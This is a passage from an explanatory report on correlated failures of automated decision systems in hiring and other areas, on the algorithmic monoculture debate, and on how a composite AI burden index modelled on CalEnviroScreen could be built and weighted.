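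A developer that reports a lower error rate may therefore have done little for the people whom every product fails. But items that three products all fail on may simply be hard, or may be mislabeled, in which case a correct answer counts as a failure. The items were also test photographs, recordings and texts, so the study shows that products fail on the same inputs but does not follow any customers.

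Toups and colleagues compared two skin-disease models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images, using biopsy results as the ground truth. Both pairs failed together more often than the baseline rate, and the doctors' outcomes overlapped more than the models' did, so replacing software with people does not guarantee independent errors. But the models' overlap varied with skin tone, while the doctors' did not vary significantly. The models' rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest.

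### Four million job applications

The best evidence on real people comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who followed 3.4 million applicants through pymetrics' hiring software from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. If someone applies for another position within 330 days, the next model scores their stored game results.

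This design gives the models a common source of error, because one bad afternoon can affect all of a person's applications for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, so a rejection by one company automatically meant a rejection by another. But few applicants applied to two companies that shared a model, so nearly all the overlap in rejections arose between different models.

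About 534,000 people applied to more than one position. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. As a rough comparison, if positions decided independently and each rejected 42% to 50% of applicants, 3% to 6% of people would get no recommendation after four applications and at most 0.1% after ten. Those rejection rates are close to the average in the data. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate. The observed share of people with no recommendation exceeded that baseline for every number of applications, by more than chance can explain.

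The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. There may also be a selection effect, because people who find a job usually stop applying. Those who reach a tenth application may be weaker candidates on average, and they would then be rejected more often regardless of what the models had in common.

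A simulation avoids this problem. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so the vendor could score a random sample of applicants with models for positions they had never applied to. This produced results for 939 people and 495 models, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers restricted each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had actually assessed that person. This left an average of 145 models per person. When the researchers drew from these at random, people needed 25 applications before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%. Under independence, ten applications were enough, as expected with a rejection rate of about one half (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%). The figure of 25 is approximate, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. A recommendation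 only puts an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would probably take more applications.

The study has other limits. About 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, so the data cannot show any overlap for them. Applicants rejected by every pymetrics model may have found work with employers outside the data. The researchers did not observe whom employers hired, and they treated a missing recommendation as a rejection. That is reasonable for positions that averaged 2,404 applications, although they cite research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking.

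Most importantly, the hiring data include no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so a 1 means only that an applicant was rejected, and the rejection may have been correct. In the datasets of Toups and colleagues, a 1 means an error, because the right answer is on record.

### Disparities within positions

A pooled audit of these applications misses racial disparities that affect many people. About 11% of testable positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions drew 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. About 5% of positions had adverse impact against Asian applicants, and these drew 15% of applications from Asian applicants.

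If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of this gap, except in architecture and engineering.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 had done so, so they expect the true totals to be higher. They measured adverse impact and systemic rejection separately, so the results do not show whether Black applicants were also more likely to get no recommendation anywhere.

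### The comparison with 108 companies

To see whether overlap is normal in hiring, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. The experimenters had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. The independence baseline fits the results well. The table shows the share of invented applicants who got no callback from any company.

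| Applications sent | Invented applicants | Baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that excess rejection may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. The comparison with Kline and his co-authors' experiment supports this idea less than it appears to. They made the applications about equally appealing in other respects to isolate the effects of traits such as race and age. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and employers who notice the same differences will reject the same people without sharing software. An experiment that removes most of those differences will find little overlap in rejections, whether or not the employers share a vendor.

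Bommasani and colleagues also treated two invented résumés as one person if they had the same name and matched on traits such as race, gender and age group, even when other details differed. A better test would follow comparable real applicants through two sets of employers, one served by a single vendor and the other by several.

### Language models as recruiters

Some employers now screen applicants with large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. To test whether different models would judge applicants differently, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. Across 349 models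 on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they were from different companies. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. If the link between accuracy and shared errors has held, the errors of current models may overlap more, though there should be fewer of them.

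Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. That is far more than under random ranking, but far less than the 75% who would have got none if every firm had used the same model and so interviewed the same quarter. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

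Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, linked much of the agreement to one stage of training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Bone and colleagues compared both versions of ten open models from different providers. Each model chose which of two job candidates to call back, in 760 pairings across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, and repeated each choice 20 times.

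A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Ten models choosing independently at even odds would exclude about 1%.

Most of the increase seems to come from greater agreement about qualifications. Measures of how well a candidate matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices. But the models also became more alike in their bias against older candidates. Post-training made them 3.6 percentage points less likely on average to choose an older candidate, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

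These rates would not carry over directly to a real job search, where each employer would have a different pool of candidates. All ten models saw the same pair, so a decent candidate with a strong rival could lose ten times. The low rate for base models is also weak evidence in their favor, because it partly reflects erratic choices, and even choosing by coin toss would almost never exclude the same person ten times.

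### When some cases are harder than others

Systems can fail together even if they share no software or data, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose three systems each fail on 20% of cases. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 0.8% of cases (0.2³). Now suppose a quarter of the cases are hard, and each system fails on 56% of those and 8% of the rest, which still averages 20%. Even if errors are independent within each group, all three systems fail on 4.4% of cases (0.25 × 0.56³ + 0.75 × 0.08³), more than five times the 0.8% figure.

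Toups and colleagues tried a model of this kind on their own data. It fitted best when 20% to 30% of cases were hard and products failed on them two to five times as often as they did overall, which the researchers consider extreme. They also looked for direct signs of difficulty in one set of faces that ten people had labelled. The products failed together more often when the labellers disagreed, but some excess joint failures remained even when the labellers were unanimous.

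The skin images fit the difficulty explanation better. The models' joint failures matched the baseline almost exactly on images that both dermatologists got right, but exceeded it on images that both got wrong. Only 155 images were in the second group.

Toups and colleagues keep the plain baseline because difficulty depends on who or what is judging. An unfamiliar accent may be hard for three products trained on similar recordings but easy for the speaker's neighbours. Adjusting the baseline for difficulty would then discount failures caused by a weakness the products share.

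Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on this choice. They reanalysed the leaderboard data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also co-wrote, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It sets the probability that model *j* gets question *i* right at

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and the parameter a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Once the researchers accounted for differences in question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

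They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any overlap. In the ten-person matrix, for example, an analyst could sort people into types by their rows, so that persons 1 and 2 belong to a type that all three systems always fail. Within each type, each system's result is the same for everyone, so the systems' errors count as independent. Three systems need at most eight types (2³). These types only restate the data, but the matrix alone can't rule them out as an explanation.

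Adjusting for difficulty can also hide real similarity. Analysts usually have to infer difficulty from the systems' own answers, so when the systems are nearly identical, every case they all get wrong looks hard. Jo and colleagues trained 40 similar random forest models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The models appeared uncorrelated when analysed on their own, and their similarity showed only after the researchers added other kinds of models that disagreed with them. If every employer in a market used closely related software, their systems could appear uncorrelated in a difficulty-adjusted test for the same reason.

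Jo and colleagues advise analysts to include a varied set of systems, to choose several reasonable baselines on theoretical grounds, and to check whether the conclusion holds under each. They did not reanalyse the pymetrics applications. Outsiders would need a new agreement with the vendor to do so, because the existing one required Bommasani and colleagues to delete the data when their access ended on December 31, 2025.

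This dispute matters more for explaining why every system fails the same people than for counting them. As Toups and colleagues also point out, someone whom every employer rejects is out of work whether the cause is a shared vendor, shared training data or weak qualifications. The observed rate counts such people without any baseline. A baseline helps in choosing a remedy, since switching vendors does little for applicants whom any competent recruiter would reject. An assessor could report three figures: the observed rate, the excess over the rate expected if the systems failed independently, and the excess after adjusting for an outside measure of difficulty, such as blind human ratings of the same applications.

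### Does overlap leave people worse off?

The debate over algorithmic monoculture is largely about whether a real excess of shared rejections does much harm overall. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the debate a formal model in 2021. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate.

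They proved that each firm may prefer the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better candidates on average if both used their private rankings. This is because a second private ranking adds new information about the remaining candidates, while a second firm using the shared algorithm takes the next name on the same list.

That result concerns the quality of the people hired. Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, including Bommasani and Toups, object that monoculture may shut the same applicants out of every opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject this objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They draw on a 2024 paper by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, which points out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without however the firms choose. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are. The example with ten candidates and three firms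 had a different result only because each firm had room for everyone it liked.

Variety does not protect everyone either. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job despite coming second on both lists. If both had ranked them A, B, C, B would have got the second job.

In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture even helps successful applicants, because people at the top of a shared list get offers from every firm and can take the one they like best. Kim and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. When every firm used the same language model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the people human raters had scored highest.

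Sending many applications also gave people less of an advantage in that market. Sending thirty applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times when firms ranked people at random. The smaller advantage would benefit applicants who lack the time or money for a long search.

The argument about fixed numbers holds where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for jobs in a given month, but not for bank accounts, second medical opinions or speech recognition. A bank that wrongly turns one customer away does not have to accept another instead, so in such domains less overlap in errors means fewer people whom every system fails. The screening vendor pymetrics has no quota either, and recommends everyone who scores above 0.5. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is usually worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job.

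Even if the number of jobless people stays constant, how long each one stays jobless also matters. Ten people out of work for a year each probably suffer less than one person out of work for ten years, since long unemployment uses up savings and makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would change its rankings as people gained credentials and experience. They add that different algorithms can exclude the same person every year. If the two firms above reverse their rankings the following year, B loses again. Their first point applies poorly to pymetrics, because its models score game results, which stay on file for 330 days, rather than performance at work.

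Whether monoculture is worse for a particular group, such as a racial minority, depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every algorithm had an extreme bias against one group or another, a single shared one would certainly shut some group out, while a mixture might give every group a chance. If none had such a bias, a single algorithm would be safer and easier for auditors to inspect. Algorithms can also share a bias, as in the study by Bone and colleagues, where most of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates. Choosing among models from different companies gives little protection against a bias that most of them have.

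Hedden and Raghavan take objections about lost information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates of quality hired better people than firms with one shared estimate. A shared system that averaged all the independent estimates did slightly better still, but collecting them may be too expensive.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive concerns people whose ability is never properly tested. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a shared platform may stop showing it, and nobody discovers that the person was good. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 successive choices between two options, in which everyone picked whichever had done better so far. The choosers failed to identify the better option more often when they could all see the whole history than when separate groups each kept their own history.

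Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms freely choose their sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what it would be under the best possible choice of sources.

The proof divides the people whom firms would hire under that best choice into two groups. In the actual market, other firms have already hired the first group by the time the firm that would have hired them gets its turn, so their value is part of the market's total. The second group is still available, so the firm could have switched to the better source and expected to hire someone at least as valuable. Since it had no reason to switch, it must already be doing at least as well. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the best possible value, so the actual market reaches at least half.

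Hedden and Raghavan conclude from this line of work that monoculture can do only modest damage when firms are free to choose. A guarantee that firms lose no more than half is not very reassuring, although the worst case is probably rare. The theorem also measures only the value of the people hired, not applicants' welfare. It assumes, roughly, that a source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as to reverse them. A source biased against a group can violate this assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues derive weaker guarantees for moderate violations and show that the loss has no limit for extreme ones.

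### What the measure leaves out

In the ten-person matrix, two of the three systems fail person 3, but that person counts the same in the rate of systemic failure as persons 8, 9 and 10, who have no failures. An applicant with 24 rejections and one recommendation also counts as a success, even if no interview follows.

A lower threshold can reverse the conclusion, as it did with the three denials. In the matrix, 30% of people have at least two failures, compared with an expected 35%. An assessor should therefore publish the whole distribution of failures per person.

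All of these studies also stay within one domain. An assessor could give a tenant score, a hiring screen, a fraud check and a car insurer one column each, but full rows would then be the wrong thing to count. Cheap car insurance does not make up for a lost flat, and a lost flat and a higher premium would each count as a 1. The matrix also has no dates, so it cannot show whether one failure led to the next, and it leaves out people who have given up applying.

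## Can many AI burdens be put into one score?

A lost flat, a higher insurance premium and a stopped benefit payment have no common unit, so an assessor comparing whole communities needs another way to combine them. Environmental agencies have the same problem with ozone, contaminated soil and poverty. Many use a composite index, which puts several indicators on a common scale and combines them into one score by a fixed rule.

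California's CalEnviroScreen is a useful model because its formula is simple and its makers explain their choices. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) first released it in 2013 and published version 5.0 in July 2026. Officials have used it to help direct billions of dollars to disadvantaged communities.

### How CalEnviroScreen works

CalEnviroScreen 5.0 scores about 9,100 census tracts, which typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents each. The *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's 23 indicators, which fall into four components.

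| Component | Indicators | Examples | Half of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 8 | Ozone, pesticide use, drinking water contaminants | Pollution burden |
| Environmental effects | 6 | Cleanup sites, hazardous waste facilities | Pollution burden |
| Sensitive populations | 4 | Asthma, low birth weight | Population characteristics |
| Socioeconomic factors | 5 | Poverty, unemployment | Population characteristics |

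For each indicator, OEHHA gives every tract a percentile, the percentage of tracts with lower values. It then averages the percentiles within each component and combines the components in pairs:

Pollution burden = (exposures + 0.5 × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5

Population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2

Environmental effects get half weight because a contaminated site means that pollutants are present in a community, but not necessarily that residents come into contact with them. Finally, OEHHA scales each half of the score so that the highest tract in the state gets 10, then multiplies the two, for a maximum score of 100.

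The technical report calculates the score for a tract in Parlier, a town southeast of Fresno. The tract's drinking water is worse than almost every other tract's and its pesticide use is at the 95th percentile, but its traffic is only at the 15th. The exposure percentiles average 64.57. The environmental effects average 40.96 and get half weight, so the pollution burden is (64.57 + 20.48) ÷ 1.5, or 56.70. The two population components are 88.54 and 81.27, which average 84.91. Each figure is then divided by the highest in the state, 82.39 for pollution and 96.71 for population, and multiplied by 10, which gives 6.88 and 8.78. Their product is 60.41, which puts the tract in the top 5% in California. Its pollution burden is well below the state's highest, but its residents are among the most vulnerable.

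### The reasons for the formula

August and colleagues chose percentiles partly because they are easy to understand and work for data with any distribution. The researchers are also more confident in the order of the tracts than in the exact differences between them. A tract at the 30th percentile is not necessarily three times as burdened as one at the 10th. Percentiles also give higher scores to tracts with consistently high values than to tracts with one or two extreme ones, which fits the agency's idea of a cumulative impact.

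Another advantage of percentiles for AI is that, unlike the hazard index, they do not require safe limits. Without those limits, however, percentiles cannot show whether the highest-ranked community is in danger or whether the lowest-ranked one is safe.

OEHHA multiplies the two halves because the same pollution can do more damage to people who are poor or ill. August and colleagues cite a study of postmenopausal women in which the association between long-term particle pollution and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. They add that some people, such as children, may be ten times as sensitive to certain chemicals as others, and that emergency planners commonly calculate risk as threat times vulnerability.

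This evidence supports some interaction, but not necessarily one as strong as the formula implies. If pollution stays the same and the population score rises from 4 to 8, the total score doubles, but the association in the study was one and a half times as strong. The product is therefore better understood as a way to rank communities than as an estimate of illness.

Because the score is the product of two halves, dividing one half by a constant changes every score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The half that varies more between tracts, in proportional terms, has more influence on the ranking. The scaling therefore does not give the halves equal influence on the ranking, although August and colleagues say that it makes them contribute equally.

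### Limits on its use

OEHHA designed the tool to compare places across the state at one point in time. August and colleagues warn against using it to measure trends, because data sources and methods change between versions. They also say nobody should use it to assess a proposed action or to predict how cumulative impacts will change. A city could not use a similar AI index to forecast how a new fraud-detection program would affect its residents.

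Percentiles would be a poor measure of progress even if the methods stayed the same. If wrongly stopped benefit payments doubled in every district, each district would keep the same percentile. According to OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft*, a community's score also depends on what happens elsewhere in the state, so it can fall while local conditions stay the same.

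A percentile score also depends on the comparison group. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) gives the example of Grove Hall in Boston, where fine-particle pollution was in the top 5% for Massachusetts but only at the 29th percentile nationally. Finding out whether AI burdens are growing, or how states compare, would require the raw counts.

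### An illustrative AI burden index

The index below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It adapts the California formula to rank the districts of one state. The same method could rank occupations or benefits programs if there were enough of them, since a percentile among six programs means little.

The assessor starts with exposure records for each district and adds the number of decisions that went against residents. These decisions correspond to California's exposures. A second component, how widespread the systems are, gets half weight because a landlord's use of tenant scores does not show that anyone lost a flat. Two more components describe vulnerability. The table shows the percentiles for an invented district A, and a higher percentile always means worse.

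| Component | Indicator | Percentile | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | Benefit payments stopped after an automated flag, per 1,000 adults | 92 | Benefits agency |
| | Flats refused after a low tenant score, per 1,000 adults | 84 | Landlords and screening companies |
| | Job applications rejected by software, per 1,000 adults | 71 | Employers and vendors |
| | Car premiums raised by pricing models, per 1,000 adults | 53 | Insurers |
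| Presence of systems | Share of rented flats whose landlords use tenant scores | 58 | Survey of landlords |
| | Share of jobs at employers that use the most common hiring vendor | 62 | Contracts and survey of employers |
| Money to absorb a loss | Share of households without a month's savings | 90 | Household survey |
| | Share of renters who spend over half their income on rent | 78 | Household survey |
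| Means to contest a decision | Share of adults without home internet | 66 | Household survey |
| | Share of residents over an hour from free legal help | 86 | Legal aid offices |

The four components have averages of 75, 60, 84 and 76. The AI burden is (75 + 0.5 × 60) ÷ 1.5, or 70, and the vulnerability is (84 + 76) ÷ 2, or 80. Dividing each by ten and multiplying the results gives a score of 7 × 8 = 56. The calculation leaves out California's scaling, which would not affect the ranking.

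Surveys and public data could supply the vulnerability indicators, but the counts of adverse decisions would depend on records that agencies and companies hold. Those counts would also include correct decisions unless someone reviewed a sample of cases for errors.

Scoring missing data as zero would make a district look better off when companies withhold their records. CalEnviroScreen gives a tract with no hazardous waste facilities a zero for that indicator, but it gives no score for an indicator if the data are missing. If the hiring vendors refused to share their records, counting the missing indicator as zero would lower district A's average for adverse decisions from 75 to 57, while leaving it out would give 76.

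The most serious weakness is that district rates, like the three hiring firms' error rates, cannot show whether the systems are harming the same people. The assessor should therefore add an indicator for the share of residents who had adverse decisions in at least two areas of life within a year. Measuring this would require linked records or a household survey covering every area.

### How normalising and weighting change the ranking

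Suppose one group is at the 80th percentile for all four adverse decisions, while another is at the 99th for three and the 20th for the fourth. The first group ranks higher, with an average of 80 compared with 79.25. It would rank higher whether the second group's payments were stopped at twice the typical rate or fifty times.

A common alternative, min-max scaling, sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 100 and places the others in proportion. It preserves the relative size of the differences, but one extreme value can push the rest into a narrow range. The table compares the methods for five invented districts.

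| Stopped payments per 1,000 adults | Percentile | Min-max score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 40 | 4 |
| 8 | 60 | 6 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 |

The fourth district has four times as many stopped payments as the first, but min-max scaling makes them look almost the same. Percentiles separate those two but hide how bad the fifth district is. For AI, percentiles are probably safer while the counts remain unreliable, provided the assessor publishes the raw figures beside them. The National Academies advise that the choice of scaling method usually affects the final index less than other choices made in building it.

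Weights can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose district B's percentiles for the four adverse decisions are 50, 70, 95 and 93. Its average is 77, higher than district A's 75. If the assessor counts stopped benefit payments three times, A rises to about 81 and B falls to 68. Which district is worse off depends on how much worse it is to lose food money than to pay more for car insurance, which can't be determined statistically.

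Oregon has been choosing weights for its environmental index. According to the State of Oregon's *Oregon EJ Mapping Tool Updates* (2026), any choice of weights is "subjective", including equal ones. The state adopted principal components analysis, a statistical method that sets weights according to how the indicators vary between communities. The resulting weights ranged from 12.1% to 16.4%, close to the 14.3% that each of the seven indicators in a group would get under equal weighting.

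The method is also a poor fit for AI. Oregon's officials argue that if unemployment were identical everywhere, it would not help them decide which communities to prioritise. By the same reasoning, a faulty benefits system that harmed every district equally would get no weight, however many people went hungry. For a later version, Oregon plans to use conjoint analysis, in which people choose between sets of conditions and analysts infer the weights from their choices. This would suit an AI index better, because people who have had a payment stopped and been refused a flat can judge which harmed them more.

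An index also has weights that nobody chose deliberately. In CalEnviroScreen, exposures as a whole count twice as much as environmental effects. But there are eight exposure indicators and six environmental effect indicators, so each exposure indicator counts one and a half times as much as each environmental effect indicator.

Closely related indicators cause a similar problem. If the assessor adds debts from alleged benefit overpayments to the four adverse decisions, fraud detection will account for two fifths of that component instead of a quarter. The National Academies recommend checking how strongly indicators correlate and grouping those that overlap before calculating the total.

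### Adding, multiplying and setting thresholds

If an assessor adds burden and vulnerability scores, a group with an AI burden of 8 and a vulnerability of 3 gets the same total as a group with 5 and 6. Multiplying gives 24 and 30, so the second group ranks higher. Multiplying makes sense for financial losses, since a family with savings can survive a month without benefits. It makes less sense for a false accusation of fraud, which can humiliate people whatever their income. The studies that August and colleagues cite are about pollution, so an AI index would need its own evidence for multiplication.

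California uses other criteria besides the product. CalMatters (2026) reports that in 2026 the state's environmental agency proposed to designate the top 25% of tracts by overall score as disadvantaged, along with some others, including the top 5% by pollution burden. An AI index could have a similar rule, so that a group with very high burdens would get attention even if it scored low on vulnerability.

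CalEnviroScreen multiplies pollution by vulnerability, but it only averages the different kinds of pollution. An AI index built the same way would miss interactions between systems, such as two denials that arrive too close together for a person to appeal both. Multiplying all the AI burdens together would not solve this. The National Academies compare a community that scores 2 on each of three indicators with one that scores 5, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets of scores add up to 6, but their products are 8 and 1.25. A group badly harmed by one system would therefore rank near the bottom if the other systems had not harmed it. Measuring the interaction directly would be better, for instance by counting people who received a second denial before the deadline to appeal the first.

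Some tools use thresholds instead of a total. Under a federal tool from the Biden administration, a census tract generally counted as disadvantaged if it reached the 90th percentile on any one burden and the 65th for low income. The National Academies compare two tracts on the tool's four health indicators. One, in Miami-Dade County, Florida, qualified because it was at the 96th percentile for diabetes and the 68th for low income. The other, in Forsyth County, North Carolina, had higher percentiles on all four indicators but did not qualify because it was at the 63rd percentile for low income. Adding the percentiles would have ranked the North Carolina tract higher.

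### Should benefits reduce the score?

A score can account for a benefit finder or a helpful chatbot by subtracting benefits from burdens. This works when the benefits and burdens affect the same household's budget at about the same time.

Subtracting harms from benefits works badly when the people who gain are not the people who lose. In an invented example, a city's housing chatbot saves each user an hour, worth $20, while a faulty screening program causes ten wrongful evictions that cost the families $10,000 each. With 1,000 users, the city's score is a net loss of $80,000. If the city advertised the chatbot and reached 6,000 users, the score would rise to a net gain of $20,000, although the same ten families would still have lost their homes.

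A stricter approach is to let no benefit offset certain harms. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply this rule to companies. According to the official commentary, in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11*, a company may act to support human rights, but this does "not offset a failure to respect human rights". An assessor could apply the same rule to harms such as wrongful eviction or the wrongful loss of food assistance. Applying it to every harm would be excessive, since a slightly higher premium is not a human rights violation. The assessor and residents would have to agree on a list of the harms it covers before seeing the results.

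Environmental indices offer two other precedents. OEHHA declined to add tree canopy to CalEnviroScreen because it does not directly measure pollution burden or vulnerability, though the agency plans to evaluate it for a later version. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index does include resources. It multiplies expected losses from natural disasters by social vulnerability, then divides the result by a measure of the community's resilience.

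Division suits resources that help people recover, such as a tenants' advice service. If such a service made district A 1.4 times as resilient, its score would fall from 56 to 40. The score could never fall below zero, so the service could not turn a burden into a gain. But the assessor would have to drop the indicator for access to legal help from the vulnerability measure to avoid counting the same resource twice.

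For most purposes, it is best to report benefits separately from harms and say who receives them. A reader can then see that a district has both a popular chatbot and ten wrongful evictions, and can ask whether the chatbot helped any of the evicted families.

### When AI has caused the vulnerability

Vulnerability can result from earlier AI decisions. Suppose a district has an AI burden of 6 and a vulnerability of 5, which are multiplied to give a score of 30. An error in the benefits system then stops hundreds of payments, which raises the burden to 7. Families use up their savings, which raises vulnerability to 6, and the score becomes 42. The score would be 35 if vulnerability had stayed at 5, so the other 7 points come from the same error's effect on savings.

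Whether this is double counting depends on what the score is for. A legal aid office deciding where to send staff next month should use 42, because residents are less able to withstand another mistake. An assessor estimating how much harm the systems have already done should not use it, because the lost savings are part of the damage from the stopped payments. The assessor could instead use vulnerability data from before the error and publish both scores.

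CalEnviroScreen has the same overlap. It counts asthma as a vulnerability, although pollution contributes to asthma and is counted in the other half of the formula. In an AI index, assessors could at least avoid using the outputs of scoring systems as measures of vulnerability. A low credit score or a fraud finding may well make someone more vulnerable, but it may also come from a system that the index already covers.

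### A profile with no total

An assessor could also publish the indicators side by side without combining them. The EPA's EJScreen mapping tool showed a separate percentile for each environmental burden and gave no overall score. It multiplied each burden by a demographic index to account for vulnerability, so separate indicators can still show that the same burden harms some communities more than others.

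A profile avoids most disputes about weights and lets residents see which systems are responsible, but a program with a limited budget still has to decide which communities come first. Officials who look at ten separate numbers may weigh them inconsistently, or emphasise whichever support a decision they have already made. The National Academies warn that composite indices can encourage simplistic conclusions, but also note that an index can make assumptions explicit.

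Some comparisons need no weights. If a district C has percentiles of 80, 75, 60 and 40 for the four adverse decisions, it is below district A on all four, so A ranks higher under any set of positive weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights, because A is higher for benefits and housing while B is higher for jobs and car insurance. An assessor could publish the profiles, identify the rankings that hold under any positive weights, and use a combined score only for the rest.

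## Which studies can measure the joint effect on people's lives?

An index can rank district A above district C, but it cannot show how many of district A's evictions the AI systems caused. For that, an assessor has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

Joint effect = average outcome with all the systems − average outcome under a stated alternative

The outcome could be evictions, lost benefits, months of unemployment or a score on a distress questionnaire, measured over a fixed period. The answer can change completely depending on which alternative the current systems are compared with. In an invented example, 60 of every 1,000 tenants in a city lose their homes in a year under the current systems.

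| Alternative | Evictions per 1,000 tenants | Joint effect of the current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Staff make every decision without software | 70 | 10 fewer evictions |
| Organisations use different software | 50 | 10 more |
| The same software, with its known errors fixed | 45 | 15 more |

A council deciding whether to go back to human caseworkers needs the comparison in the first row, and an official deciding whether to order repairs needs the one in the third. An alternative with no decisions at all is rarely realistic, because somebody has to decide who gets a flat or a benefit. Researchers can't observe the same tenants under both the actual systems and the alternative in the same year, so they have to find or build a comparison to estimate what would have happened under the alternative.

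### A trial of two systems

Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison. In a factorial trial, researchers divide people at random among all the combinations of two or more treatments. In one medical trial, doctors gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a trial whose designers assumed that the two effects would simply add together.

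A trial of two AI systems, A and B, would likewise have four groups. The table shows invented eviction risks for each.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 6% |
| With A | 4% | 10% |

On its own, A adds two percentage points to the 2% baseline risk and B adds four, so the additive null predicts 8% for tenants who face both (2 + 2 + 4). But A also doubles the baseline risk and B triples it, so a multiplicative rule predicts 12% (2 × 2 × 3). The observed 10% falls between these predictions. A third rule multiplies odds and predicts about 11.5%. Walter and Belo (2023) analyse trials on all three scales in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*.

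As with chemical mixtures, whether this counts as synergy or antagonism depends on the rule used to combine the separate effects. The additive scale is usually more useful for policy because it shows how many people are affected. Removing A would prevent two evictions per 100 tenants where B is absent and four where B is present, so a city with limited funds should start where tenants face both.

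Each added system doubles the number of groups, so testing every combination of ten systems would take 1,024 groups. Researchers can instead test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. Walwyn and colleagues describe an experiment on six changes to the feedback that British clinical audits provide, which tested 32 of the 64 possible combinations on 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff. Because they left out half the combinations, the researchers could not distinguish some of the interactions from others.

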